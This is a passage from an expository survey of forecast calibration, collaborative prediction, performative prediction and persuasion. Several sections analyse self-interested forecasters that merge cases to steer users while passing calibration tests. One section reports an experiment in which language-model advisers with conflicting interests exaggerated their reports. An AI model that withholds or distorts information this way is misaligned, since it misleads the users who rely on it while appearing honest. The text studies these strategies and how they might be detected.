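This user acts on the first two rows, where the errors cancel, so the forecaster passes the user's decision calibration tests. The new measure treats the rows separately, which gives an error of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 in the first and 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 in the second.

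Hegazy and colleagues prove that if a user acts whenever the expected payoff exceeds a cutoff, no monotone reinterpretation of the expected payoffs can improve the result by more than twice this error. Here that limit is 0.10, and skipping the 50% forecasts improves the result by 0.025.

Finding the user with the worst loss in advance may be impossible when the class of users is large. Hegazy and colleagues show that for many such classes, one can still measure the error for each user who provides a payoff function. They also turn this measure into a recalibration method that repeatedly corrects the errors it finds. In their experiments, the method was competitive with commonly used ones.

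## Users who know more than the forecaster, and forecasts that change the outcome

The guarantees described so far assume that users decide from the forecast alone and that acting on the forecast doesn't change the outcome. Doctors break the first assumption whenever they also use what they learn from examining the patient. A central bank that forecasts a banking crisis may break the second, because the forecast can frighten people into causing one.

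### A doctor who can see the patient

In an example from Collina and colleagues, 80% of women and 20% of men develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If there are equally many women and men, half of all patients develop sepsis, so a forecaster that gives everyone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a doctor loses 0.4 for treating a patient who would have stayed well and 0.6 for not treating one who develops sepsis. Treating then has the lower expected loss when the chance of sepsis is above 40%.

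| Patients | True frequency | Average loss if treated | Average loss if not treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Men | 20% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| All | 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A doctor who best responds to the forecast treats everyone, for an average loss of 0.20. Treating only the women would halve the loss to 0.10. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the doctor's overall losses match what the forecasts predict, and the doctor can detect the problem only by keeping separate records for men and women.

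The doctor can't safely correct the forecast by hand either, because calibration alone doesn't show whether the forecast already accounts for the patient's sex. Suppose a woman's forecast is 50%. If the forecaster ignored her sex, her risk may well be 80%. If the forecaster took her sex into account and also found reassuring test results, her risk may really be 50%.

If the forecaster has access to the patient's sex, the remedy is multicalibration for women and men. A user with few actions can get by with less. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, use a condition called decision cross-calibration. Let c(x) be the action that the doctor's own rule of thumb would pick. For every pair of actions a and a′, the condition requires

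E[(y − f(x)) · 1{δ(f(x)) = a} · 1{c(x) = a′}] = 0.

For each pair of treatments a and a′, the forecasts must be right on average among the cases where they recommend a and the doctor's own rule picks a′. With three treatments, there are nine pairs to test. By the same argument as for swap regret, the doctor then does at least as well by following the forecast as by following the rule. The 50% forecaster fails this condition for a doctor whose rule is to treat only women, because the forecast recommends treating the men, only 20% of whom fall ill.

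None of this helps if the forecaster lacks the doctor's information. A forecaster with no data related to sex must give men and women the same average forecast, which can't equal both 20% and 80%. Sex is easy to record, but doctors can also notice things that are hard to record, such as a patient's mood, smell or reaction to touch.

Averaging the doctor's estimate with the model's can do worse than using either alone. *Collaborative Prediction* cites a 2024 proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that any fixed rule for combining two predictors sometimes does worse than both, unless it always follows the same one.

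### Exchanging estimates until they agree

A conversation can do better than a fixed formula. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs must agree once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Scott Aaronson later showed that they can come close to agreement with only a modest number of messages. But both results assume that the two reasoners can compute exact probabilities from a shared and correct starting point, which is unrealistic for a doctor and a neural network.

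Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace this assumption with a form of calibration. Each day a patient arrives, and the model and the doctor have different information. The model gives an estimate, the doctor replies with another, and they take turns revising until two successive estimates differ by less than ε. Both then learn the outcome.

A party is conversation-calibrated if, for any round and any estimates v and v′, the event happened on a fraction v of the days on which the party gave the estimate v in that round after receiving v′. The party can ignore the rest of the conversation, which keeps the number of tests manageable.

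This is enough to guarantee agreement. Let pₖ be the estimate in round k. If the party that gives it is conversation-calibrated, its errors are uncorrelated with how far it moved from the previous estimate, so

E[(pₖ₋₁ − y)²] − E[(pₖ − y)²] = E[(pₖ − pₖ₋₁)²].

Every revision therefore reduces the average squared error. As long as the two disagree by at least ε on a share δ of days, each round reduces this error by at least ε²δ. The error starts at no more than 1, so after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the two agree to within ε on all but a share δ of days.

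| What the parties exchange | Rounds needed at most | With ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| A list of d probabilities | d/(ε²δ) | 10,000 for d = 10 |
| A recommended action | 1/(εδ) | 100 |
| One probability, among n parties | 2n/(ε²δ) | 10,000 for n = 5 |

For actions, ε is measured in losses. The parties agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best action. Agreement takes fewer rounds because a disagreement worth ε to the user reduces the average loss in proportion to ε, not ε². The doctor also doesn't have to put a number on every possible outcome.

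These are worst cases, and the first is higher than necessary for a single yes-or-no outcome. A calibrated yes-or-no forecast has a squared error of at most 0.25, so about 250 rounds are enough. But no doctor will exchange 250 estimates about one patient, so the result is useful only if real conversations end much sooner, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

The doctor must be conversation-calibrated too. An algorithm can make the model conversation-calibrated whoever it is paired with, but it can't do the same for the doctor. If doctors are too confident whenever they overrule the model, the revised estimates may be worse than the originals.

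### Agreeing without learning anything

Two parties can agree on a forecast without using all the information they have between them. Suppose an event happens exactly when two fair coin flips differ, and each party sees one flip. Both forecast a 50% chance, so they agree immediately, although together they could have predicted the event with certainty.

Conversation calibration doesn't guarantee that a conversation will help, even when it could. For example, suppose an infection raises a blood marker by 10 points. Half of all patients normally have a level of 10 and the other half 20, and half of each group is infected. The model has today's reading, while the doctor knows the patient's normal level.

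| Reading | Model's estimate | Truth if the normal level is 10 | Truth if the normal level is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Not infected | (does not occur) |
| 20 | 50% | Infected | Not infected |
| 30 | 100% | (does not occur) | Infected |

The doctor's own first estimate is always 50%, so no formula that combines the two first estimates can improve on the model's. But a doctor who receives an estimate of 50% from the model can infer that the reading was 20, and then knows whether the patient is infected. *Collaborative Prediction* proves that this kind of interaction can be necessary even when the best rules for each party alone and for both together are linear.

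A doctor who repeats the model's estimate is also conversation-calibrated, but the two agree at once and learn nothing from each other. To rule this out, the paper requires that neither party have any conversation swap regret. This means that on the days when a party gave the estimate v after receiving v′, no rule in some chosen class, using that party's own information, may have a lower squared error than v. The doctor who repeats 50% fails this requirement because, on those days, a rule that gives 100% to patients with a normal level of 10 and 0% to the others would have made no errors.

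With this stronger requirement, the final estimates can match the best rule in a class that uses both parties' information, provided the class meets one condition. Whenever a joint rule beats the best constant forecast, some rule that uses only one party's information must also beat it, if only slightly, and this must hold in every possible population. Linear rules meet the condition, so two parties who share only their estimates can do as well as the best linear rule based on all their data. The coin flips violate it if the joint class includes the rule "the flips differ", because neither flip alone helps predict the outcome. This approach can't work with a weaker condition, because wherever the condition fails, some forecasts have no swap regret for either party but still do worse than a joint rule.

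### Several forecasts and no conversation

Often a user has forecasts from several sources but can't question any of them. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, show that knowing each forecaster is calibrated can reveal more than any of the forecasts does alone. In their example, two calibrated experts forecast rain:

| Days | First expert | Second expert | Actual frequency of rain |
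|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Middle third | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Last third | 67% | 33% | 67% |

The user can work out the last column without seeing any weather. The second expert gives 67% only in the first third, so it must rain on 67% of those days. The first expert gives 33% in the first two thirds, so it must rain on 33% of those days overall, which means it never rains in the middle third. Averaging the experts' forecasts would have given 33% for the middle third. A user who loses 1 for each wrong guess has an average loss of 0.33 when following either expert, and 0.22 when using both to work out the last column.

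Usually, many different sets of true frequencies are consistent with the forecasts. Guo and colleagues then recommend the rule with the smallest worst-case loss over all these sets, much as Kiyani and colleagues do for a single forecaster. Linear programming can find this rule. Its average loss is guaranteed to be no higher than that of following the best single expert, because following one calibrated expert gives the same average loss under every consistent set of frequencies.

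The cautious rule may do no better than following one expert, though. In another of their examples, an event happens half the time, one expert gives 33% or 67%, and the other gives 17% or 75%. Converted to losses, a missed event counts as 3 and a false alarm as 1, so the user should act above 25%. The cautious rule guarantees an average loss of 0.357, the same as following the second expert alone. A user who also knew that the experts' information was independent, given the outcome, could reduce the loss to 0.333. The improvement comes from cases where the first expert says 67% and the second says 17%. The true probability is then 29%, just high enough to act, but the user can't work this out from calibration alone.

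A user can learn the cautious rule over time from the forecasts alone if the combinations of forecasts come from a fixed distribution. This helps when outcomes arrive late or never. If the user sees outcomes, it is better to record how often the event follows each combination. Either way, the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten experts who forecast in steps of 10% can produce 26 billion of them.

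### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for predictions that can change what they predict. The change can make a forecast wrong or make it come true.

In an invented example of a bank run, depositors can withdraw their savings at a loss of 0.2, or leave them in the bank and lose 1 if there is a run. They therefore withdraw when the forecast chance of a run is above 20%. If they all withdraw, the chance of a run is 90%, and otherwise it is 5%.

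| Published forecast | What depositors do | Frequency of runs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stay | 5% | 0.05 |
| 90% | Withdraw | 90% | 0.20 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. In both cases depositors estimate their losses correctly, and no depositor could have done better alone, since staying during the likely run would have meant an average loss of 0.90. Yet the second forecast makes depositors four times worse off. A calibration test can't detect this, because it only compares a forecast with the outcomes that followed it.

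Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls this the difference between stability and optimality. A forecaster is performatively stable if no benchmark rule would have done better on the outcomes its own forecasts produced. It is performatively optimal if no such rule would have done better on the outcomes the rule itself would have produced. Both bank forecasts are stable, but only the first is optimal for depositors.

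### Forecasts that defeat themselves

When people react against a forecast, it isn't obvious that a correct one exists. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that forecasts can influence outcomes and still be right on average, but they didn't explain how to find such forecasts.

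Perdomo handles forecasts that change the outcome by using sequential forecasting algorithms that pass their tests even when an adversary sees each forecast before picking the outcome. These algorithms therefore also work when the public reacts to the forecasts. Running one on n cases gives a randomized forecaster for new cases, as it did for omniprediction. The errors shrink at a rate of 1/√n however people react to the forecasts, even if their behavior changes suddenly at a threshold.

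These algorithms need tests that change gradually with the forecast, so they can fail users who act on a threshold. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50%. The chance of a jam is 10% if they avoid it and 90% if they don't. A forecaster that randomly issues either 50% or very slightly more passes every gradual test, because the errors of +40 and −40 percentage points cancel. But the drivers avoid the road when it is usually clear and take it when it is usually jammed, so they are wrong 90% of the time.

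No other forecaster would satisfy these drivers' decision calibration tests either. Any forecast of 50% or less is at least 40 points too low, and any higher forecast is more than 40 points too high. The earlier guarantees for forecasts made in sequence avoid this problem by requiring the adversary to choose before seeing the random draw, but drivers can choose after reading the published forecast.

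Forecasts may be uninformative even when they are nearly right. In Perdomo's example, the true chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. Randomizing around 50% again passes every gradual test, but its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. Always forecasting 0% would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

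### Forecasting what each action would lead to

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, avoid the circularity by changing the question. Their forecaster gives the chance of the outcome under each action that the user could take. Suppose a school can put a student in one of two support programs, and the chance of graduating depends on the match:

| Student | Chance of graduating with program A | Chance of graduating with program B |
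|---|---|---|
| First kind | 80% | 20% |
| Second kind | 20% | 80% |

If the school has been assigning programs at random, an ordinary forecaster that predicts graduation from the kind of student gives everyone 50%. This forecast is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a program. Adding the program as a second input to a logistic regression doesn't fix this, because neither the kind of student nor the program is correlated with graduation on its own. The forecaster has to capture how the two interact.

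Write p(x, a) for the forecast if case x gets action a, and y(a) for the outcome that would follow. For each loss ℓ, let a*(x) be the action with the lowest expected loss according to these forecasts. The forecaster is a performative omnipredictor with error ε if

E[ℓ(a*(x), y(a*(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(h(x), y(h(x)))] + ε

for every loss in the loss class and every rule h in the benchmark class. Each side counts the outcomes that its own rule brings about, so this is a guarantee of optimality, not just stability. The losses can even conflict. One user may want an event to happen and another may want to prevent it, and the same forecasts tell each of them what to do.

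The proof is the two-step argument from ordinary omniprediction, except that each simulated outcome comes from the forecast for the action taken. Kim and Perdomo learn such a forecaster using data from a randomized trial, in which each case receives an action at random. The number of cases needed grows polynomially with 1/ε and the number of actions, but only logarithmically with the number of losses and benchmark rules.

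The guarantee assumes a yes-or-no outcome and finitely many actions. An action may change the outcome of a case but not which cases arrive or what their features are. Each case's outcome must also depend only on that case and the action it receives. This last assumption seems reasonable for a student in a support program, unless places are limited or students influence one another.

It is plainly false for depositors, since a run depends on what everyone else does. We could instead treat each bank as a case and a government guarantee of its deposits as the action. But each bank then gets only one action. The government and a speculator can each use the forecasts to work out which action they should prefer, but if they disagree, only one of them can have it. And if publishing a forecast can itself cause a run, choosing what to publish is also an action, and the choice between publishing 5%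 and 90% depends on whose losses count.

Forecasting each action separately also creates an incentive problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast exists again if it is conditioned on something that separates it from the outcome, but the usual proper losses generally still don't reward correct forecasts.

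The bank example shows why. Suppose the chance of a run is 99% without a guarantee and 30% with one. An honest forecaster reports both numbers, the government issues the guarantee, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.21. A dishonest forecaster claims that the chance is 99% either way. The government sees no point in paying for a guarantee, a run almost certainly follows, and the expected squared error is 0.01. Calibration tests wouldn't expose the lie, because no bank ever gets the guarantee. A randomized trial would expose it, but few governments would be willing to choose at random which failing banks to guarantee.

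## Calibrated forecasts that say less than the forecaster knows

A forecaster that cares what its users do can influence them without ever failing a calibration test. It merges cases it could tell apart and gives them all the same forecast, the frequency of the event in the merged group. This coarse forecast is fully calibrated but leaves out some of what the forecaster knows. The base-rate forecaster is the extreme case, because it merges all cases into one group. A forecaster with its own interests will choose carefully which cases to merge, and economists already had a theory of that choice.

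### Persuading a judge

In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a model called Bayesian persuasion. A sender will learn something that a receiver needs to know, but the two have different interests. Before learning it, the sender publicly commits to a rule for what to report in each case. The receiver knows the rule, draws the correct conclusion from each report, and takes the action that is best for the receiver.

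An example with a judge and a defense attorney comes from Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge loses 1 for each wrong verdict. Without any information, the judge convicts everyone and has an average loss of 1/3. An attorney who reported the truth would win acquittals for the innocent third. The attorney does better by reporting "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones:

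| Report | Share of cases | Guilty among them | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Innocent" | 2/3 | 50% | Acquit |
| "Guilty" | 1/3 | 100% | Convict |

If we assume that the judge acquits when both verdicts are equally good, the attorney wins two thirds of the cases, although two thirds of the defendants are guilty. The judge understands the reports perfectly but gains nothing from them, and is still wrong in a third of the cases.

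If the attorney replaced the two reports with "50% likely to be guilty" and "100% likely to be guilty", these forecasts would be fully calibrated. A calibrated forecaster therefore faces the attorney's problem of how to sort cases into groups when the user will learn only the frequency in each group. The judge believes the attorney's reports because the judge knows the rule behind them, whereas the user of a forecast may know only that past forecasts matched the outcomes.

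### What a calibration test allows

Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, prove that this difference doesn't matter. Their forecaster knows the true probability in each period and announces a forecast. The user doesn't know how outcomes arise or how the forecaster chooses its forecasts, and only compares past forecasts with past outcomes. The user best responds to each forecast as long as the average gap between the two stays within a tolerance that gradually shrinks to zero. Otherwise, the user ignores the forecast and the forecaster incurs a penalty.

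Ten days of weather, five of them rainy, illustrate the test. Each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before.

| Forecaster | Forecasts, five days each | Rainy days after the higher forecast | Rainy days after the lower forecast | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% and 20% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| Coarse | 60% and 40% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| Extreme | 100% and 0% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | No |

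To get a calibrated forecast of 60%, the forecaster combines two days with a true chance of 80% for every day with a true chance of 20%. In general, let λᵢ be the share of cases with true probability pᵢ, and suppose the forecaster puts a fraction Gᵢⱼ of them into the group with forecast fⱼ. That group's share of all cases is νⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢGᵢⱼ, and the forecast is calibrated when

νⱼfⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢGᵢⱼpᵢ.

Mathematicians call the new distribution of forecasts a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful one, because it has the same average but is less spread out. Jain and Perchet proved that, in the long run, a calibrated forecaster can produce every such contraction and no other distribution. Their proof assumes that the true probabilities take finitely many values and that long-run frequencies settle to the same values whatever happened at the start.

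The forecaster's best long-run payoff therefore equals the best payoff in the matching persuasion problem, provided that the penalty for failing the test is large enough. The penalty matters because failing occasionally can make the outcomes in the remaining periods more favorable. The gain from this is at most proportional to the number of failures, so a large penalty outweighs it. A good record thus replaces the public commitment that the attorney needed to be believed.

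A forecaster doesn't need knowledge to pass the calibration test, because Foster and Vohra's method lets a forecaster stay calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. Knowledge lets the forecaster choose which cases to merge under one forecast.

### Finding the best mixture

The function u(f) gives the forecaster's average payoff when it announces f and the user best responds. If the attorney gets 1 for every acquittal, u is 1 for forecasts of guilt up to 50% and 0 above that. Calibration requires the forecasts to average 2/3, the overall share of guilty defendants.

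A forecaster that mixes two forecasts gets an average payoff on the straight line between their points on the graph of u. The best payoff is therefore the height, at the required average, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below u, which economists call the concave envelope. For the attorney, the envelope is flat at 1 up to 50% and then falls in a straight line to 0 at 100%. Its height at 2/3 is 2/3, which is the attorney's share of acquittals. The attorney gets this payoff by mixing the forecasts at the two ends of the sloping line, 50% and 100%.

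If the forecaster is uncertain, the construction covers only the range between the lowest and highest true probabilities, since merging can't produce anything more extreme. For a yes-or-no outcome, this shortcut works when there are only two true probabilities. With more, matching the average no longer guarantees that a set of forecasts is possible, so the forecaster has to search among the contractions directly.

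### A platform that profits from engagement

Jain and Perchet apply the method to a financial platform. The market is either good or bad each day and has a 95% chance of staying the same the next day. The true chance of a bad day is therefore 5% after a good day and 95% after a bad one, and each case occurs half the time.

The platform benefits in two ways. Users who read a vague forecast spend more time on the platform looking for further information, which gives it an engagement payoff that is highest at 50% and zero at 5% and 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, which is worth κ(f − 0.5)². For suitable weights on the two parts, the platform does best by announcing 15% and 85%. One such choice is κ = 12.8 with a weight of 1 on engagement:

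| Forecasts | Engagement | Reputation | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% (truthful) | 0 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 15% and 85% | 1.44 | 1.57 | 3.00 |
| Always 50% | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |

Because u is symmetric around 50%, its two peaks have the same height, and the concave envelope joins them with a flat line. The platform could also guarantee itself roughly the value in the last row without knowing how the market behaves.

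To stay calibrated, the platform randomizes:

| True chance of a bad day | Probability of announcing 15% | Probability of announcing 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| 95% | 1/9 | 8/9 |

Since the two kinds of day are equally common, 8/9 of the days with a 15% forecast have a true chance of 5% and 1/9 have a true chance of 95%. The market is bad on (8 × 5% + 95%)/9 = 15% of those days. It is bad on (5% + 8 × 95%)/9 = 85% of the days with an 85% forecast. Both forecasts are right on average, even though the platform sometimes announces 15% when it knows the chance is 95%.

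Now suppose a user loses 1 on a bad day unless insured, and insurance costs 0.10. This user should insure when the chance of a bad day is above 10%. With truthful forecasts, the user goes uninsured at 5%, for an expected loss of 0.05, and buys insurance at 95%, for a loss of 0.10, so the average loss is 0.075. With coarse forecasts, both 15% and 85% are above the threshold, so the user buys insurance every day and loses 0.10.

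| User | Average loss, truthful | Average loss, coarse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insures at a price of 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Insures at a price of 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Guesses the outcome and loses 1 if wrong | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

No user can gain from the merging. A user's lowest expected loss, as a function of the probability, is the minimum of several straight lines, one for each action. This function is concave, so its value at an average of several probabilities is at least the average of its values at those probabilities.

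### Which guarantees would reveal the merging

Decision calibration doesn't help the insurance buyer, because the coarse forecasts are fully calibrated and so pass all its tests. The buyer's actual loss equals the expected loss of 0.10.

Omniprediction does help if the benchmark class contains the informed rule, "buy insurance if the market was bad yesterday". That rule loses 0.075, which is 0.025 less than the platform loses, so the platform can't be an omnipredictor with error below 0.025. A multiaccuracy test also detects the problem, because the platform's forecasts after bad days average 77%, while the true frequency is 95%.

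These checks need the information available to the forecaster, as well as a record of forecasts and outcomes. Anyone can look up yesterday's market, but a platform may base its forecasts on private data. Outsiders then can't write down the informed rule and test the platform against it, so an auditor would need access to the platform's inputs.

Users could also ignore the stated probabilities, treat each forecast as a label, and take whichever action has worked best after it. Jain and Perchet study such users and find that the forecaster can still get its persuasion payoff from them, and sometimes more. In their example, the forecaster uses one label for a true chance of 20% and another for 80%, then swaps the labels halfway through. The users' records still reflect the first half, so for most of the second half they earn 3.8 per round when the best action would earn 6.4. The forecaster's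 average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.55. A calibration test would have caught the swap, so users who rely only on experience give up that protection.

### Using up an allowed calibration error

Practical tests tolerate some miscalibration. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) ask how a forecaster would exploit that tolerance if users best respond to its forecasts whenever the expected calibration error is at most ε.

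In the courtroom example, the attorney could place guilty defendants amounting to a third of all cases under the 50% forecast while keeping it perfectly calibrated. Each further guilty defendant adds 0.5 to the total calibration error, so allowing an error of ε = 0.05 lets the attorney add guilty defendants from another tenth of all cases. The 50% forecast then covers 77% of cases, and 57% of those defendants are guilty. The judge, who still takes the forecast at face value, is wrong in 43% of all cases, compared with 33% when convicting everyone. The avoidable loss is 0.10, or 2ε, the most that the bound in the first section allows. With ε = 1/6, the attorney would win every case.

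Feng and Tang characterize the best forecaster when its payoff depends only on the user's action. Its highest forecasts are too high, its lowest are too low, and those in between are exactly right, though the group that is too high or the group that is too low may be empty. They note that neural networks often make similar errors, and suggest treating a network's training loss as the forecaster's interest. The analogy is loose, since ordinary training doesn't reward a network for influencing what anyone does.

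A larger allowance can also help the user. In another of their examples, an event has a chance of 10%, 85% or 100%, and one action can give the user a high payoff but is safe only when the event is certain. A perfectly calibrated forecaster merges the 85% and 100% cases into a forecast of 90%, which leads the user to an action the forecaster likes. The user never learns when the event is certain, and has an average payoff of 0. With ε = 0.05, the forecaster can announce 90% for the 85% cases alone. It no longer needs the certain cases to raise the average, so it reveals them, and the user's average payoff rises to about 2.2. But with any ε above 0.05, the forecaster announces 100% when the event isn't certain, and the user's losses are unlimited.

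### Steering people for their own good

The forecasters so far knew the true probabilities. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies a sender who has only past data and whose forecasts reach a whole population. The sender has a finite list of candidate forecasters and may choose among them at random for each forecast. The mixture must be approximately decision-calibrated for every user's own actions, so that each user who best responds to the forecasts has low swap regret. Among the mixtures that meet this condition, the sender looks for the one that best serves the sender's own goals.

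Their algorithm treats this as a game. One player picks the forecaster that is best for the sender after subtracting penalties for failed tests, and the other keeps adjusting the penalties to put more weight on the worst failures. The average of the first player's choices comes close to the best mixture allowed. For H candidates and N users with m actions each, a yes-or-no outcome and a failure probability δ, the number of cases needed is about

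log(HNm/δ)/ε⁴.

With a million candidates, a thousand users with two actions each, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 240,000 cases, ignoring constants. The number doesn't depend on how many different inputs there are. For a single user, the sender does nearly as well as a sender who knows the full distribution and must choose from the same decision-calibrated mixtures.

Tang and colleagues have public-spirited senders in mind. A government agency might forecast growing conditions in a way that leads farmers to plant a wider variety of crops, or a utility company might forecast stress on the power grid to encourage people to save electricity.

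Here is an invented example of the second case. The chance of grid stress is 10% on half of all days and 50% on the rest. A household that cuts back loses 0.29 in comfort, and one that doesn't loses 1 if the grid is under stress. Each household that cuts back also gives the others benefits worth 0.25 in total.

| Forecasts | Days when households cut back | Loss from own choices | Benefit from others | Net loss |
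|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% (truthful) | Half | 0.195 | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| Always 30% | All | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Every household is better off when all of them see the coarse forecast, even though each would make better choices for itself with truthful forecasts. This is because each household ignores how its choices benefit others.

This is a reasonable case for steering, but it doesn't depend on anything users can check. The sender's goal is an input to the algorithm, which works equally well for a company that wants to sell insurance. Decision calibration gives users the same assurance in both cases, so they would need some other reason to trust whoever sets the goal.

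### Language models with a conflict of interest

While these results describe what a forecaster could do, *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests how eight language models behave as advisers whose interests differ from the user's. The adviser sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends the user a message, and the user then picks a number a. The user's loss is (a − ω)² and the adviser's is (a − ω − b)², so the adviser does best when the user overshoots ω by b.

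In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed in 1982, the adviser makes no public commitment and its messages are not tested for calibration. When adviser and user each respond optimally to the other, the adviser reveals only which of a few intervals contains ω, and each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. With b = 0.12, at most two intervals fit, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1.

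The researchers collected 39,569 messages and scored how much they reveal about ω, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Adviser's bias b | Most intervals in theory | Most information in theory | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
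| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported ω + b instead of being vague. With b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The models sent almost the same messages when instructed to maximize the adviser's payoff as when instructed to be honest.

The models' forecasts were exaggerated but left out very little information, so a user with records of past cases could subtract the bias and recover ω. The platform's forecasts are unbiased, but the platform has removed distinctions between cases that a user can't recover from any record of forecasts and outcomes.

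Some of the models could produce coarse messages when prompted. After a hint that gave the number of intervals, the four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four did so in at most 0.5%. The reasoning models may have remembered a textbook formula instead of working out the intervals. To check this, the researchers also gave hints with an impossible number of intervals. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash still regularly stated the correct intervals, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

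This result doesn't show that language models won't hide information for gain, because hiding it gave the adviser no advantage in this experiment. The simulated user learned from the data what each message meant and corrected for any constant exaggeration. With b = 0.12, an adviser that revealed everything had an expected loss of b² = 0.014, while one that used the two intervals would have lost 0.050. Hasani Balyani and colleagues make the same point and propose testing models in settings where vagueness benefits the adviser, as it benefits the platform.

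### Competition between biased advisers

A user who can't trust any one adviser may still be able to rely on several with different biases. Collina and colleagues show how this could work by adding a prosecutor to the courtroom. The judge now gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 if the judge convicts a guilty defendant and 1 if the judge convicts an innocent one. The defense attorney gets 2 if the judge acquits an innocent defendant and 1 if the judge acquits a guilty one. Neither lawyer shares the judge's goals, but their payoffs always add up to the judge's.

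| Situation | Judge | Prosecutor | Defense attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lawyer ignores the other | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| The prosecutor reveals the truth | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge without information would convict everyone. The attorney uses the rule from the start of this section. Once the prosecutor takes the attorney into account, revealing the truth doubles the prosecutor's payoff. More generally, if the judge gets less than 2, the two lawyers' combined payoff is also less than 2. Full disclosure would raise their total to 2, so at least one of them would gain by disclosing everything. The judge therefore gets 2 in every equilibrium (a situation where neither lawyer can gain by changing strategy alone).

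The general theorem replaces the lawyers with AI providers. Provider i has payoff Uᵢ(a, y), and the user has payoff u(a, y). The theorem assumes that there are non-negative weights wᵢ and a constant c such that

| Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

for every action and outcome. If a provider that shared the user's goals could show the user the best action, then in every equilibrium the user does at least as well as with that provider, minus 2ε. If the user instead tries out all the providers and then signs up with the best one, the same bound holds without the condition about showing the best action.

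The condition on the weights is plausible in some markets. Suppose several medical AI systems each favor the drugs of the company that sponsors them, but are otherwise aligned with the patient's interests. If every relevant company sponsors a system, the biases cancel in the average. Biases could also cancel because training errors are random. But with two actions and two outcomes, the paper's bound requires about 250 independently trained models to bring a simple average within 0.1 of the user's payoffs with 95% confidence. Most users could choose from far fewer.

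Choosing the weights to fit the user can do better than a simple average. Collina and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated providers, each a language model with a slightly different prompt. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted combination had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single provider, though the "human" judgments in that test also came from a language model. On real movie ratings, the error was more than 70% lower, while the simple average did worse than the best single provider. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

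These tests show that suitable weights can exist, but they don't show that competition leads providers to disclose what they know. To examine that, the researchers computed equilibria in three small simulated markets with up to six providers. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, and adding a second provider usually raised it considerably.

Real markets may not behave this way, because the theorem assumes that providers reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute, and that users understand each provider's strategy well enough to draw correct conclusions from its answers. Competition also can't remove a bias that all providers share. If every platform profits from engagement, every weighted average of their objectives also rewards engagement, and competition gives none of them a reason to replace 15% with 5%.

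## When the forecast is a written answer from a language model

The users in earlier sections mostly received numerical forecasts. People who ask a language model a question usually get a paragraph instead, and have to judge for themselves how likely each claim is to be true. Their estimates can be poor even when the model's own probabilities are excellent.

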